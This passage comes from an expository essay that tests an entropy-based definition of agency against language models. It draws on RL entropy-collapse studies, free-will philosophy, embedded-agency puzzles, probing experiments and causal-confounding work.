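In games against an opponent who adapts, however, unpredictability is itself an advantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of rounds to an opponent who notices. The only safe policy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The theorem about deterministic policies does not apply here, because the opponent's behaviour depends on the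 player's policy and not just on the current state. A deterministic best reply exists again if the opponent has fixed habits.

Designers can also make randomness optimal by rewarding it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used training algorithm, adds a bonus for the policy's entropy to the reward. For a single decision between actions worth 10 and 8, with a bonus weight of 1, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.88, which gives H(A|S) = 0.53 bits. This probability comes from the same softmax formula, with values in place of scores and the bonus weight in place of temperature. The designer therefore controls the amount of choice by setting the bonus weight.

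### Training can use up the randomness

Language models now get a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, the program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the tokens in the better solutions more likely. Researchers have repeatedly found that the model's entropy falls quickly during this training, often to nearly zero, and they call this entropy collapse. They report entropy as an average per token, usually in natural-log units, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

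Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw it in every large set of runs where nobody intervened to keep entropy up. According to an online summary of *The Entropy Mechanism* (2025), which covers eleven models, entropy had dropped by 73% after the first twelfth of training, and the models had by then made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relation between performance R and entropy H:

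R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b come from the data. As H falls, performance R rises. When H reaches zero it can fall no further, so R stops at b − a.

Later work found similar declines. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model whose entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. According to *STARE* (2026), raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse.

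In the three-token example, if training rewards "tea", already the most likely token, and raises its score from 2 to 4, entropy falls from 1.20 bits to 0.40. If it rewards "water" instead and raises its score from 0 to 1, entropy rises to 1.41. Cui and colleagues showed that whether entropy rises or falls depends on whether the model already favoured the tokens that training makes more likely. For most of training it did, because a competent model's likely tokens tend to be good ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) likewise traces the entropy collapse mainly to tokens in answers that scored above average.

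It is less clear that a model must lose entropy to improve. When Jin and colleagues adjusted an entropy bonus during training to keep entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Cui and colleagues' methods for slowing the collapse in entropy also helped. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods in an open-source training library, reports that one of them kept entropy more than ten times higher than the standard method did and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2.

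On the other hand, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which training a model directly to reduce its entropy improved its performance. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on two sizes of model and found that higher entropy did not reliably go with better or worse results. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, and its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. Yu and colleagues also found that entropy was higher in wrong answers than in right ones, with a statistically clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons on shared questions. Much of H(A|S) in these models therefore reflects uncertainty in answers that turn out to be wrong.

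A collapsed model can still meet the choice condition, which only requires a value above zero. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model passes if it samples from its full vocabulary. The value can also add up over a long answer. At 0.001 bits per token, an answer of 3,000 tokens has 3 bits of choice, three times as much as the coin wired to a light switch. The same model might have no choice with top-p set to 0.95.

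## Is an undetermined output a choice?

A random number generator, a rounding error or a coarse log can each raise H(A|S) above zero, but whether uncertainty from any of these sources has anything to do with choosing is a separate question. Philosophers debating free will have long argued over the same question about people.

### The case for open alternatives

When someone decides between tea and coffee, it seems that both must be possible until the moment of decision. If the past had already settled that they would choose tea, they would have nothing left to decide. Helen Steward bases her account of agency on this thought in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). For her, an action settles something that nothing earlier had settled, so a world whose past fixed every later event would contain no actions and no agents. She counts many animals as agents. *Artificial Agency and Large Language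 Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) quotes her definition of agents as "entities that things can be up to" and illustrates it with a cat. Whether the cat scratches the couch can be up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair cannot.

Steward's view supports the idea behind the choice condition but requires more than the condition measures. H(A|S) can be above zero merely because S leaves something out, whereas Steward requires that nothing in the past, recorded or unrecorded, fix the action. A language model that samples with a pseudo-random generator fails this test because the seed is part of the past and helps fix the output. Engineers could replace the generator with a device that amplifies quantum noise, which may be undetermined. But Steward also requires that the agent settle what happens, and in this case the noise would settle it instead.

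Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, keeps the requirement of real alternatives but argues that they can exist even if physics is deterministic. He distinguishes what is possible given the physical state of the world from what is possible given the agent-level state, a much coarser description of the agent and the surroundings. Suppose Ana wants a hot drink, likes tea and coffee equally, and has both in front of her. A vast number of arrangements of her neurons fit that description. Under deterministic physics, each arrangement leads to exactly one drink, but some lead to tea and others to coffee. Both drinks are therefore possible given her agent-level state, even though only one is possible given her physical state.

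Let M be Ana's complete physical state, S her agent-level state and A her action. The conditional entropy H(A|M) is zero, while H(A|S) is above zero. H(A|S) is one bit if, given S, physical states that lead to tea and to coffee are equally likely.

This is the best defence available to Hafez and colleagues, because it gives them a principled way to decide what belongs in S. S should contain exactly what the best agent-level explanation of the behaviour includes. Nobody would explain a customer-support agent's decision to escalate a case by citing the state of its random number generator, so the seed stays out. The same rule removes the thermostat's 0.33 bits of choice, because a good explanation of its behaviour has to include the tenths of a degree missing from the log. However, researchers who follow this rule need reasons to describe the system as an agent before they can fix S, so they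 cannot use H(A|S) on its own to find out whether it is one.

List accepts that his account would fail if physical determinism ruled out alternatives at the agent's level. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, claims to show that it does. He builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions to which List's approach is committed, and in that model physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. The underlying worry, in Ana's case, is that her agent-level state always comes with some particular arrangement of neurons, and that arrangement allows only one drink. List replies to such worries that our best theories of human behaviour describe people at the agent's level, so we should take the possibilities in those theories at face value. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "possible" should mean possible given everything or only given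 what matters to the explanation.

### Applying the view to AI systems

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets three conditions for free will. A system needs intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It needs alternative possibilities to choose from. It also needs causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. List tests for all three by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as meeting them, and he says we should not expect the algorithms to be indeterministic or the behaviour to be unpredictable.

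In List's view, a thermostat does not qualify, since a mechanical explanation of it works well. A system qualifies if it is so complex that, as with people, explaining it without goals and choices is infeasible in practice. List thinks some AI systems are plausible candidates. He takes seriously the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so may lack stable beliefs, but he regards that as largely an empirical matter.

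This account is the best defence of the choice condition, but two of its features fit badly with that condition. The first is that it allows predictable people to have choices. For example, List dislikes alcohol and orders a non-alcoholic drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict this, and a log of his orders would give H(A|S) = 0, but he maintains that the choice is his and that he could order something else. His alternatives are drinks he could order, even if none of them ever appears in the log.

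The other feature is causal control. In List's analysis, my intention to vote yes causes my arm to rise only if I would not have raised it without the intention and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. Sampling can break the second condition. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.64. If its internal states amount to an intention to look up the order, it does something else in 36% of runs despite having the same intention. In that case, more choice by the entropy measure means less control. One could answer that the draw itself forms the intention, but then nothing in the agent's earlier goals or beliefs explains why it formed that intention rather than another.

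The philosopher Frank Martela reached a firmer conclusion in a 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* He applied the same three conditions to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and to Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argued that the only viable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He called this functional free will and distinguished it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He added in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that the conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

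Voyager is a more informative case than the drone, because Martela invented the drone and could decide how it behaves. Neither case depends on sampling. Even at temperature zero, Voyager would still have to break its goals into plans and revise them, so an observer would have the same reasons to describe it as facing alternatives. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects to the whole strategy by distinguishing functional autonomy from free will, and cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. List treats consciousness as a separate issue, neither necessary nor sufficient for free will.

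### Replaying a decision

Peter van Inwagen's *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000) contains the best-known argument that an undetermined decision is not up to anyone. In its thought experiment, Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state just before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times. She sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and as the replays add up, the share in which she tells the truth settles around some figure. Someone watching would come to see the next replay as a matter of chance. The original decision differed from the replays in no relevant way, so it was a matter of chance too, and it is hard to see how it could have been up to Alice.

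Anyone can resample a language model from the same prompt, which is impossible with a person. A thousand samples of the support agent would give about 640 lookups, plus or minus 15 or so, and about 200 escalations. Only the random draws explain why one run ended in a lookup and the next in an escalation, because the customer and the agent were the same in both.

Van Inwagen's replay differs from resampling because God restores everything. Doing the same in a computer would mean restoring the random number generator too, and all thousand outputs would then be identical. Resampling restores only the context and the settings, so it is a replay at the agent's level, where List locates alternatives. The results still look like chance, so anyone who uses List's view to defend the choice condition faces van Inwagen's problem at that level.

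The choice condition uses H(A|S), which is the entropy of the frequencies in such a replay, averaged over the states from which it could start. If Alice tells the truth in half of the runs, her decision has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two options. Hafez and colleagues therefore count variation across replays as evidence of agency, whereas van Inwagen used it to argue that a decision is not up to the agent.

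Alfred Mele and other philosophers make a related argument that doesn't involve replays. Imagine two people who are identical in every respect, including character, reasons and effort, until the moment of decision, when one lies and the other doesn't. Nothing about either person explains the difference, so it seems to be luck. If two copies of the support agent received the same complaint, and one looked up the order while the other refused to help, that difference would also seem to be luck.

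Robert Kane, who believes that free will requires indeterminism, offered the most developed reply in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and is torn between stopping to help and going on. Kane suggests that she is trying to do both. Each effort interferes with the other, and this conflict creates undetermined activity in her brain, so it is not settled which effort will succeed. But whichever does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own. Chance does not always remove responsibility. A man who swings his arm at a glass table may have only an even chance of breaking it, but he is still responsible if it breaks.

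Critics answer that which of her efforts wins is still a matter of luck. Even if Kane is right, his reply applies to few of the random draws in a language model. His account requires competing reasons and indeterminism that arises from the competition between them. A sampler's random numbers come from a separate routine that works the same way whether the candidates are "help" and "refuse" or two synonyms. A reply could have 40 bits of uncertainty about wording and 0.01 bits about whether to help, and H(A|S) would be the sum of the two.

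### Choosing as selection by evaluation

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Many of them think that choosing means considering options, evaluating them, and acting on the result because of the evaluation, all of which a deterministic system can do.

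In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Daniel Dennett describes two chess programs that play a long series of games against each other on a deterministic computer. Similar games are more useful than an exact replay for understanding what it means to say that a program could have castled when it didn't. If the whole computer returned to the same state, any program would make the same move again, so a replay can't distinguish one program from another. But a program that examined castling, rated it below another move, and castles when the position is slightly different has an ability that a program with no castling routine lacks, even though both are deterministic.

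On this view, a system can choose without meeting the choice condition. A chess program that always plays its highest-rated move scores zero on H(A|S). A program that picks uniformly among the 20 legal opening moves scores log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, on the first move without evaluating any of them. A researcher could test which program chooses by changing its evaluation, for instance by raising the value of castling, and seeing whether its moves change. The first program's moves would change, but the second program has no evaluation to alter.

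The entropy of actions is the sum of H(A|S), the variation that remains once the state is known, and MI(S;A), the variation that depends on the state. For the yes-or-no assistant, these were 0.47 and 0.53 bits. Hafez and colleagues place choice in the 0.47 bits, where the assistant departs from its usual response for no reason, while a compatibilist would look for it in the 0.53 bits, where the reply depends on what the user wrote. MI(S;A) doesn't measure choice either, since it is above zero for a thermostat, which doesn't compare options. But it at least rises when a system responds more reliably to its situation.

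Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, applies Dennett's approach to language models, treats them as deterministic systems, and emphasises whether they respond to reasons. List also draws on Dennett but is more reluctant about chess computers. He notes that one can describe a chess computer as a rule that assigns a next position to each position, without mentioning choice, and concludes that crediting it with free will would be an over-interpretation. In a footnote he raises a good objection to his own argument. If one can state the rule only by mentioning the function that rates the moves, the explanation still includes the choosing. This seems to be true of any strong program, because a table listing its move in every possible position would be far too large to write down.

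### An agent that can work out its own action

If choosing consists of comparing options, a deterministic agent poses a puzzle, because only one of its options will happen and an agent that knew enough about itself could work out which. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and decide, have examined how to treat the other options.

In his 2008 essay *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains "could" by describing how a planning program chooses. The program starts from the present situation, marks as reachable every outcome that one of its actions would lead to, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the best one. Saying that an outcome "could" happen means that the program has marked it as reachable, not that the laws of physics leave it open. The program needs the mark because it hasn't finished deciding.

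This works as long as the program cannot reason about its own decision. The five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2018), shows what can go wrong when it does. A program can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It has access to its own source code, looks for a proof of what each action would pay, and takes whichever pays more. Let X be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The trouble arises as follows:

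1. In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if the program takes the five, the claim about the ten is true, and so is X.
2. If the program finds a proof of X, it takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The program can therefore prove that if X has a proof, X is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a formal system which can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So X has a proof.

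If the program finds this proof before one with the correct payoffs, it takes the five. It has made no logical error, since X is true. But the claim that the ten pays nothing is true only because the program never takes the ten.

A similar problem affects agents that use probabilities. To calculate the expected payoff conditional on taking an action, an agent divides by the probability that it takes that action. If it is certain it will not take the ten, it has to divide zero by zero. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent acts at random a small fraction of the time. If it picks one of the two notes at random in 1% of cases, it takes the less favoured note with probability 0.005, so both expected payoffs are defined.

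Such an agent meets the choice condition with 0.045 bits, but this only appears to support Hafez and colleagues. The agent makes its decisions by comparing, in the other 99% of cases, and the randomness just keeps the comparison meaningful. Exploration can also mislead the agent. Suppose an employer dismisses anyone who tosses a coin before signing a contract. An agent that had signed only at random would conclude that signing leads to dismissal, although signing after deliberation would not.

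Another remedy, which uses no randomness, is to add a rule that if the program ever proves it will not take some action, it must take that action immediately. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so a program whose proofs are reliable can never find such a proof, and it cannot rule out any action by its own reasoning. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". The program's behaviour is still completely determined, so H(A|S) is still zero.

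Alternatives may therefore need to be open only to the agent's own reasoning while it deliberates. Entropy cannot measure this kind of openness. If a chess position and a program together determine the next move, the conditional entropy of the move is zero, even if the program takes an hour to compute it and nobody, including the programmer, could have predicted it.

### Does a model represent the option it rejects?

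Researchers can look inside a language model to investigate whether it compares options. Neuroscientists have done something similar with rats, finding that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, can represent places ahead on one path and then the other. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for a counterpart in Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google.

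Each puzzle described a small network in which actions A and B led along separate branches to rewards. Gemma had to answer with the letter of the better action. Sion recorded Gemma's internal activations just before the answer and trained a probe, a small separate model, to identify points on the branch that Gemma was about to reject.

The main test failed by criteria fixed in advance. The probe had to pick the right point out of six in both members of a pair of related puzzles. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used only a few features of the text and the model's answer. Later checks showed that the probe was a poor instrument, since it could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. An improved probe scored 68.8% on development data, but a decoder using a simple trick scored 81.8%. There were only two candidate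 points at that depth, one on each branch, so the decoder identified the one on the chosen branch and named the other.

Sion then redesigned the puzzles so that elimination could not work. Each branch now split into one continuation that led to a reward and another of equal length that led nowhere. Paired puzzles swapped these roles on the rejected branch and kept the correct action the same. The improved probe compared the activation before the answer with the activations at the candidate labels. In the "late" puzzles, the lines that differed came after the labels, so the label activations were identical across the pair and could not reveal the swap. In the "early" puzzles, those lines came before the labels, so the label activations could differ. Guessing would score 0.50.

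| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation on the chosen branch | 0.756 | All puzzle variants |
| Continuation on the rejected branch, late | 0.521 | 141 families of puzzles |
| Continuation on the rejected branch, early | 0.703 | 118 families |
| Continuation on the chosen branch, identical label activations | 0.712 | 26 families |

Sion warns against concluding from 0.756 and 0.521 that the model represents only the path it takes. The two figures come from different mixtures of puzzles, and the closer comparison, with 0.712, rests on 26 families that he selected after seeing results. All the figures in the table are exploratory, and he never tested the difference on fresh data. The 0.521 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18), but a probe can miss information that is there. The early puzzles suggest that information about the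 rejected branch is sometimes readable. Sion also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), who found traces of unused correct continuations in several other tasks.

Even if a probe could clearly read the rejected branch, that would show only that the information is present. The most important step is to show that the model used it to decide. For that, researchers would have to alter the representation of one branch and see whether the answer changed, which Sion did not attempt.

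In all these experiments, Gemma answered with whichever of the two letters scored higher, without sampling, and repeated runs gave bit-identical activations. H(A|S) was therefore always zero. Under the choice condition, the model had no choice in any puzzle, and this would have been true even if the probe had shown that it compared both branches and took the better one.

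## When does an output affect what comes next?

Gemma never sampled in Sion's puzzles, so it scored zero on both choice and effect. When a model does sample, its effect score depends heavily on what the researcher counts as S'.

### Four interfaces for one model

Suppose the model that continued "Would you like some" with "tea", "coffee" or "water", and had 1.20 bits of choice, writes alone with no reader and no limit on its context size. S is the text so far, A is the next token, and S' is the text with that token added. S and A together determine S', and S' shows both S and A, so forward and backward uncertainty are zero and so is ΔH. Effect equals choice, 1.20 bits, because the new text contains the token. This is the same as the recorder case. The model fails the asymmetry condition, so it is not an agent under the February definition.

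Now suppose the context holds only n tokens and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. S and A still fix S', so forward uncertainty is still zero. But S' no longer shows the dropped token, and backward uncertainty is whatever remains unknown about it:

H_b = H(n + 1 consecutive tokens) − H(the last n of them)

If the text is stationary, the last n tokens have the same entropy as the first n. The subtraction then gives H(A|S), the uncertainty about the newest token given the n before it. So ΔH = −H(A|S), and the model meets the asymmetry condition whenever it has any choice. Both results are new calculations from the February definitions and do not appear in the paper.

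A model with room for 100,000 tokens would therefore lack agency until its context was full and it began to lose earlier tokens. Products handle a full context differently. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which summarise early turns or discard old material when space runs out. An engineer who changed how a tool does this could change whether the model counts as an agent.

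In dialogue, S' is the other party's reply, so effect depends on how that party responds. Suppose the model recommends tea or coffee with equal probability. If a customer orders the recommended drink 90% of the time, the model has 0.53 bits of effect. The model has no effect on a customer who reads questions from a prepared list, even though it has done the same thing. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues analysed, 36.4% of users' later messages were largely self-contained, meaning the model could answer them without seeing anything earlier. This figure doesn't measure effect, since a user may change the subject because the last answer was satisfactory. If the researcher instead defines S' as the whole transcript, effect becomes equal to choice, even for the customer with the list, because the transcript contains the recommendation.

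The fourth interface gives the model tools. In the formal model of Hydari and Iqbal, the state includes files, database contents and web pages as well as the conversation. The software reads an action from the model's text, carries it out, and updates the state with the action and the tool's output. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, asks a question or issues a credit, each with probability one third. If S' is the full state, effect is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the log records which action the agent took. If S' is the customer database alone, effect is 0.92 bits, because only a credit changes the database. If the payment system silently rejects every credit, effect on the database is zero, but effect on the full state is still 1.58 bits. An agent with all its tools disconnected can therefore still meet the effect condition if S' includes its log.

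A complete log also changes the asymmetry. Let O be what the tool returns, so that S' consists of S, A and O. Backward uncertainty is zero and forward uncertainty is H(O|S,A). ΔH is therefore positive whenever the tool's output is uncertain. An agent that checks a news page would meet the asymmetry condition because the news is unpredictable, even if it used greedy decoding and had no choice.

| Interface | S' | Effect | ΔH |
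|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone, unlimited context | Old text plus the new token | Equals choice | 0 |
| Writing alone, fixed-length context, stationary text | The latest n tokens | Equals choice | −H(A\|S) |
| Dialogue | The other party's reply | Anything from zero to choice | H(S') − H(S,A), usually negative |
| Tools, complete log | Old log, action and tool output | Equals choice | H(O\|S,A), zero or positive |

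The same model, with the same weights and sampling temperature, counts as an agent in some rows and not in others. Hafez and colleagues could rightly reply that every measurement requires choosing where to put the instrument, but a doctor expects roughly the same diagnosis whether she takes a patient's temperature under the tongue or under the arm.

### A word-pair generator

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to imitate English using only the frequencies of word pairs. One way is to write down a word, open a book at random, read until that word appears, write down the word after it, and repeat with the new word on another page.

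Suppose the fixed-length context has room for one token. Let S be the last word, A the word drawn, and S' the last word after the draw, so that S' = A. The language has three words, "the", "cat" and "dog". After "the", the generator draws "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, and after either animal it always draws "the", so half of the words are "the". Choice is one bit after "the" and zero after an animal, which averages 0.5 bits. Effect is also 0.5 bits, since S' is the drawn word. ΔH is −0.5 bits, because either animal could have come before "the". The generator meets all three conditions.

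Every stationary word-pair generator, in any language, also has a bi-predictability (P) of exactly one third, the value that the companion paper on reinforcement learning treats as a signature of agency. This is because S, A and S' each have the entropy of a single word, and S and A together account for all the entropy in S'.

Anyone who regards the three conditions as sufficient has to call this procedure an agent. They could accept that and say its agency is minimal, but then the finding that language models have agency would only put them in a class that includes a table of word pairs. Ranking systems by their scores in bits would not help, because a model that uses more context can usually narrow down the next word further. A word-pair generator will therefore tend to have more choice per word than a good language model.

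A more promising reply is to require that S' lie outside the system. This excludes the generator, which only adds to its own text, and any language model that writes alone. But if the generator's words appear on a screen and a passer-by answers them, its output informs something outside it, and it meets the conditions again. The other reply is that the conditions are necessary for agency but not sufficient, and that the generator lacks something else agency requires.

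### Information without influence

The generator's draws do at least determine its next state. A barometer shows that a device can meet the effect condition without influencing anything.

Let S be today's weather, A the barometer's reading this evening, and S' tomorrow's weather, which is wet or dry. This evening's air pressure is equally likely to be low or high, regardless of today's weather. Tomorrow will always be wet if the pressure is low and dry if it is high. The barometer shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time, and the pressure itself is not recorded in the log.

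The barometer's reading is independent of today's weather, so choice is one bit. Knowing the reading reduces the uncertainty about tomorrow's weather from one bit to 0.47 bits, so effect is 0.53 bits. Wet and dry days are equally common throughout, so the loop is stationary and ΔH is −1. The barometer therefore has agency under the February definition.

The air pressure is a confounder, a hidden common cause that moves both the needle and the weather. To find out whether the needle influences the weather, someone has to move the needle. If a technician tosses a coin every evening to decide whether to force the needle to "low" or "high", the next day is wet half the time in either case. Researchers write do(A) for an action set from outside like this, so here P(wet | A = low) is 0.9 but P(wet | do(A = low)) is 0.5.

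The interventional version of the effect condition replaces the first kind of probability with the second:

Effect_do = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a P(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,do(a)) · log₂ [ P(s'|s,do(a)) / Σ_b P(b|s) P(s'|s,do(b)) ]

A researcher replaces the system's actions with random ones drawn at the same frequencies in each state, lets the world respond, and calculates MI(A;S'|S) from the new log. The barometer scores zero, and the coin wired to a light switch still scores one bit. The thermostat still scores zero because it takes only one action in each state.

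Language models are a case where MI(A;S'|S) measures causal influence, provided S is the entire context. *Heads or Tails* (2025) represents a language model as a causal model in which the input tokens and the random numbers come from outside and together determine the output. Once the context is fixed, the reply varies only because of the random numbers, which can affect the user's next message only through the reply. Sampling therefore works like a randomised experiment. This supports Hafez and colleagues' description of MI(A;S'|S) as the agent's "active causal contribution".

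The argument fails if S is less than the entire context. In their dialogue experiments, Hafez and colleagues computed their quantities from token frequencies, which discard most of a conversation's content. Two people discussing whales will both use the word "whale" even if neither is listening to the other. With a summary that coarse, the topic can be a common cause of what both people say, like the air pressure.

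Engineers who build planners have the same problem. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, which lets a planner compare actions before taking one. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that such a network learns from logs of what happened next, while the planner needs predictions of what would happen if it acted differently. In a synthetic test, the network with the lowest prediction error did not represent at all where an action enters the scene. The paper proposes predicting two futures from the same state, history and noise, one with the action and one with a neutral action, and attributing only the difference to the action.

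### When a model treats its own output as evidence

Confounding can also mislead the system that acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns correctly that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

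Now the model has to open a box without being told where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random, say box 1, and then treats this pick as if the expert had made it. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, and it is wrong half the time.

The expert's records are like the barometer's. If A is the box opened and S' is the prize's location, effect is one bit, even though opening a box doesn't move the prize. The two are linked because the expert knows where the prize is, which is information the model doesn't have when it acts.

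Let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's action and o what it observes afterwards. Updating on the action as if it were an observation gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ,a)

Treating it as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o|θ,a)

The second formula drops P(a|θ), the evidence the action would have provided if an expert had taken it. The model can then learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

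Ortega and colleagues also tried this on a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert being imitated pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3 at random and wins nothing. Its belief that lever 3 is the best starts at 0.20 and should fall to 0.08. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the belief instead rises to 0.33, because the pull raises the belief more than the loss lowers it. In three simulated runs of twenty pulls, imitators that counted their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever twice. In three runs where the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it tried more levers at the start and ended up mostly pulling the right one.

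In a chatbot, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but both enter the context as the same kind of token. If the model guesses what is on a menu, that guess may then affect its later output as if it were information about the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the user's messages make the hidden facts clear, and more when they are ambiguous. They propose letting the model act during training, adding its action to the history, and then training it on what an expert would have done at that point. The expert has to be available during training, because recordings can't show what the expert would have done after a mistake they never made.

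*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) restates the problem for agents made from predictors. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) places it in a wider class of imitation problems with hidden confounders. A standard example is a self-driving car whose input includes the dashboard. The brake light is on whenever the recorded driver is braking, and braking drivers usually keep braking, so the light predicts the next action without being a reason for it.

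Experiments on language models show something similar, though they do not establish the mechanism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, with advice attributed to another model, and either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. Gemma never changed its answer when the first answer was shown and the advice was neutral.

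The same weights produced both answers, so the first answer gave the model no new information about the city. The visible answer still acted like extra evidence, as Ortega and colleagues would predict, but a tendency to keep a text consistent would have the same result. The experiment does show that a model's output can affect its later output, because the researchers controlled whether the first answer appeared.

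Huang and colleagues found the same kind of carry-over in conversations with real users, and call it context pollution. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for code that used another. The model copied a setting from its first program into the second, which caused a bug. The bug disappeared when the researchers removed the earlier reply. They also tested four models, the largest being GPT-5.2, with each old reply replaced by a one-sentence summary. Another model often rated the resulting answers as good as or better than those based on the full history.

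A predictor can also mispredict its own future actions. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a race with two trails. The ridge trail forks into a branch that leads quickly to the finish and one that leads into a chasm. Both branches of the forest trail reach the finish slowly, which counts as success with probability 3/4. A model that assumes a coin toss at every later fork rates the ridge at 1/2 and the forest at 3/4, so it takes the ridge with probability 0.4. But if it applied the same method at the ridge fork, it would always take the safe branch. The correct rating for the ridge is therefore 1, and a model that predicted its own behaviour correctly would take the ridge with probability 0.57.

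Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces this error. When actions have fixed outcomes, the retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature. So as a model gets better at predicting its own actions, H(A|S) tends to fall, which counts against the model under the choice condition.

Some researchers do want agents to treat their own actions as evidence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), idealised agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and update those beliefs on both their actions and their perceptions. This lets them reason about other agents that are trying to predict them. The two approaches are compatible if we are careful about what an action is evidence for. Picking box 1 can be evidence about how a model picks boxes, but not about where the prize is.

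### Does a language model have a feedback loop?

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thinks language models confuse their outputs with observations because they had no outputs to observe during most of their training. He explained this to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* using active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and can reduce its errors either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. For example, someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea can pick one up.

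Kulveit describes a language model in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict existing text, as a system of this kind that only perceives. After release, its outputs do change the world, since people post its text online and act on its advice. But those changes reach its successors only when developers collect new training data, so the loop from action to learning is very slow. He predicts that tightening the loop would make models more like agents and better at recognising themselves. He compares the model to someone who sees a building only through hundreds of security cameras and can most quickly find out which figure is theirs by waving a hand.

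Filan objected that the loop is already closed, because every token a model samples goes back into its context and affects the next one. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model runs, but replied that nothing learned this way is stored. Filan's loop is the first of the four interfaces and satisfies the effect condition. Kulveit is asking for a system that learns what its actions do, which the effect condition doesn't measure. A difference between models trained with and without such a loop would be evidence of that learning.

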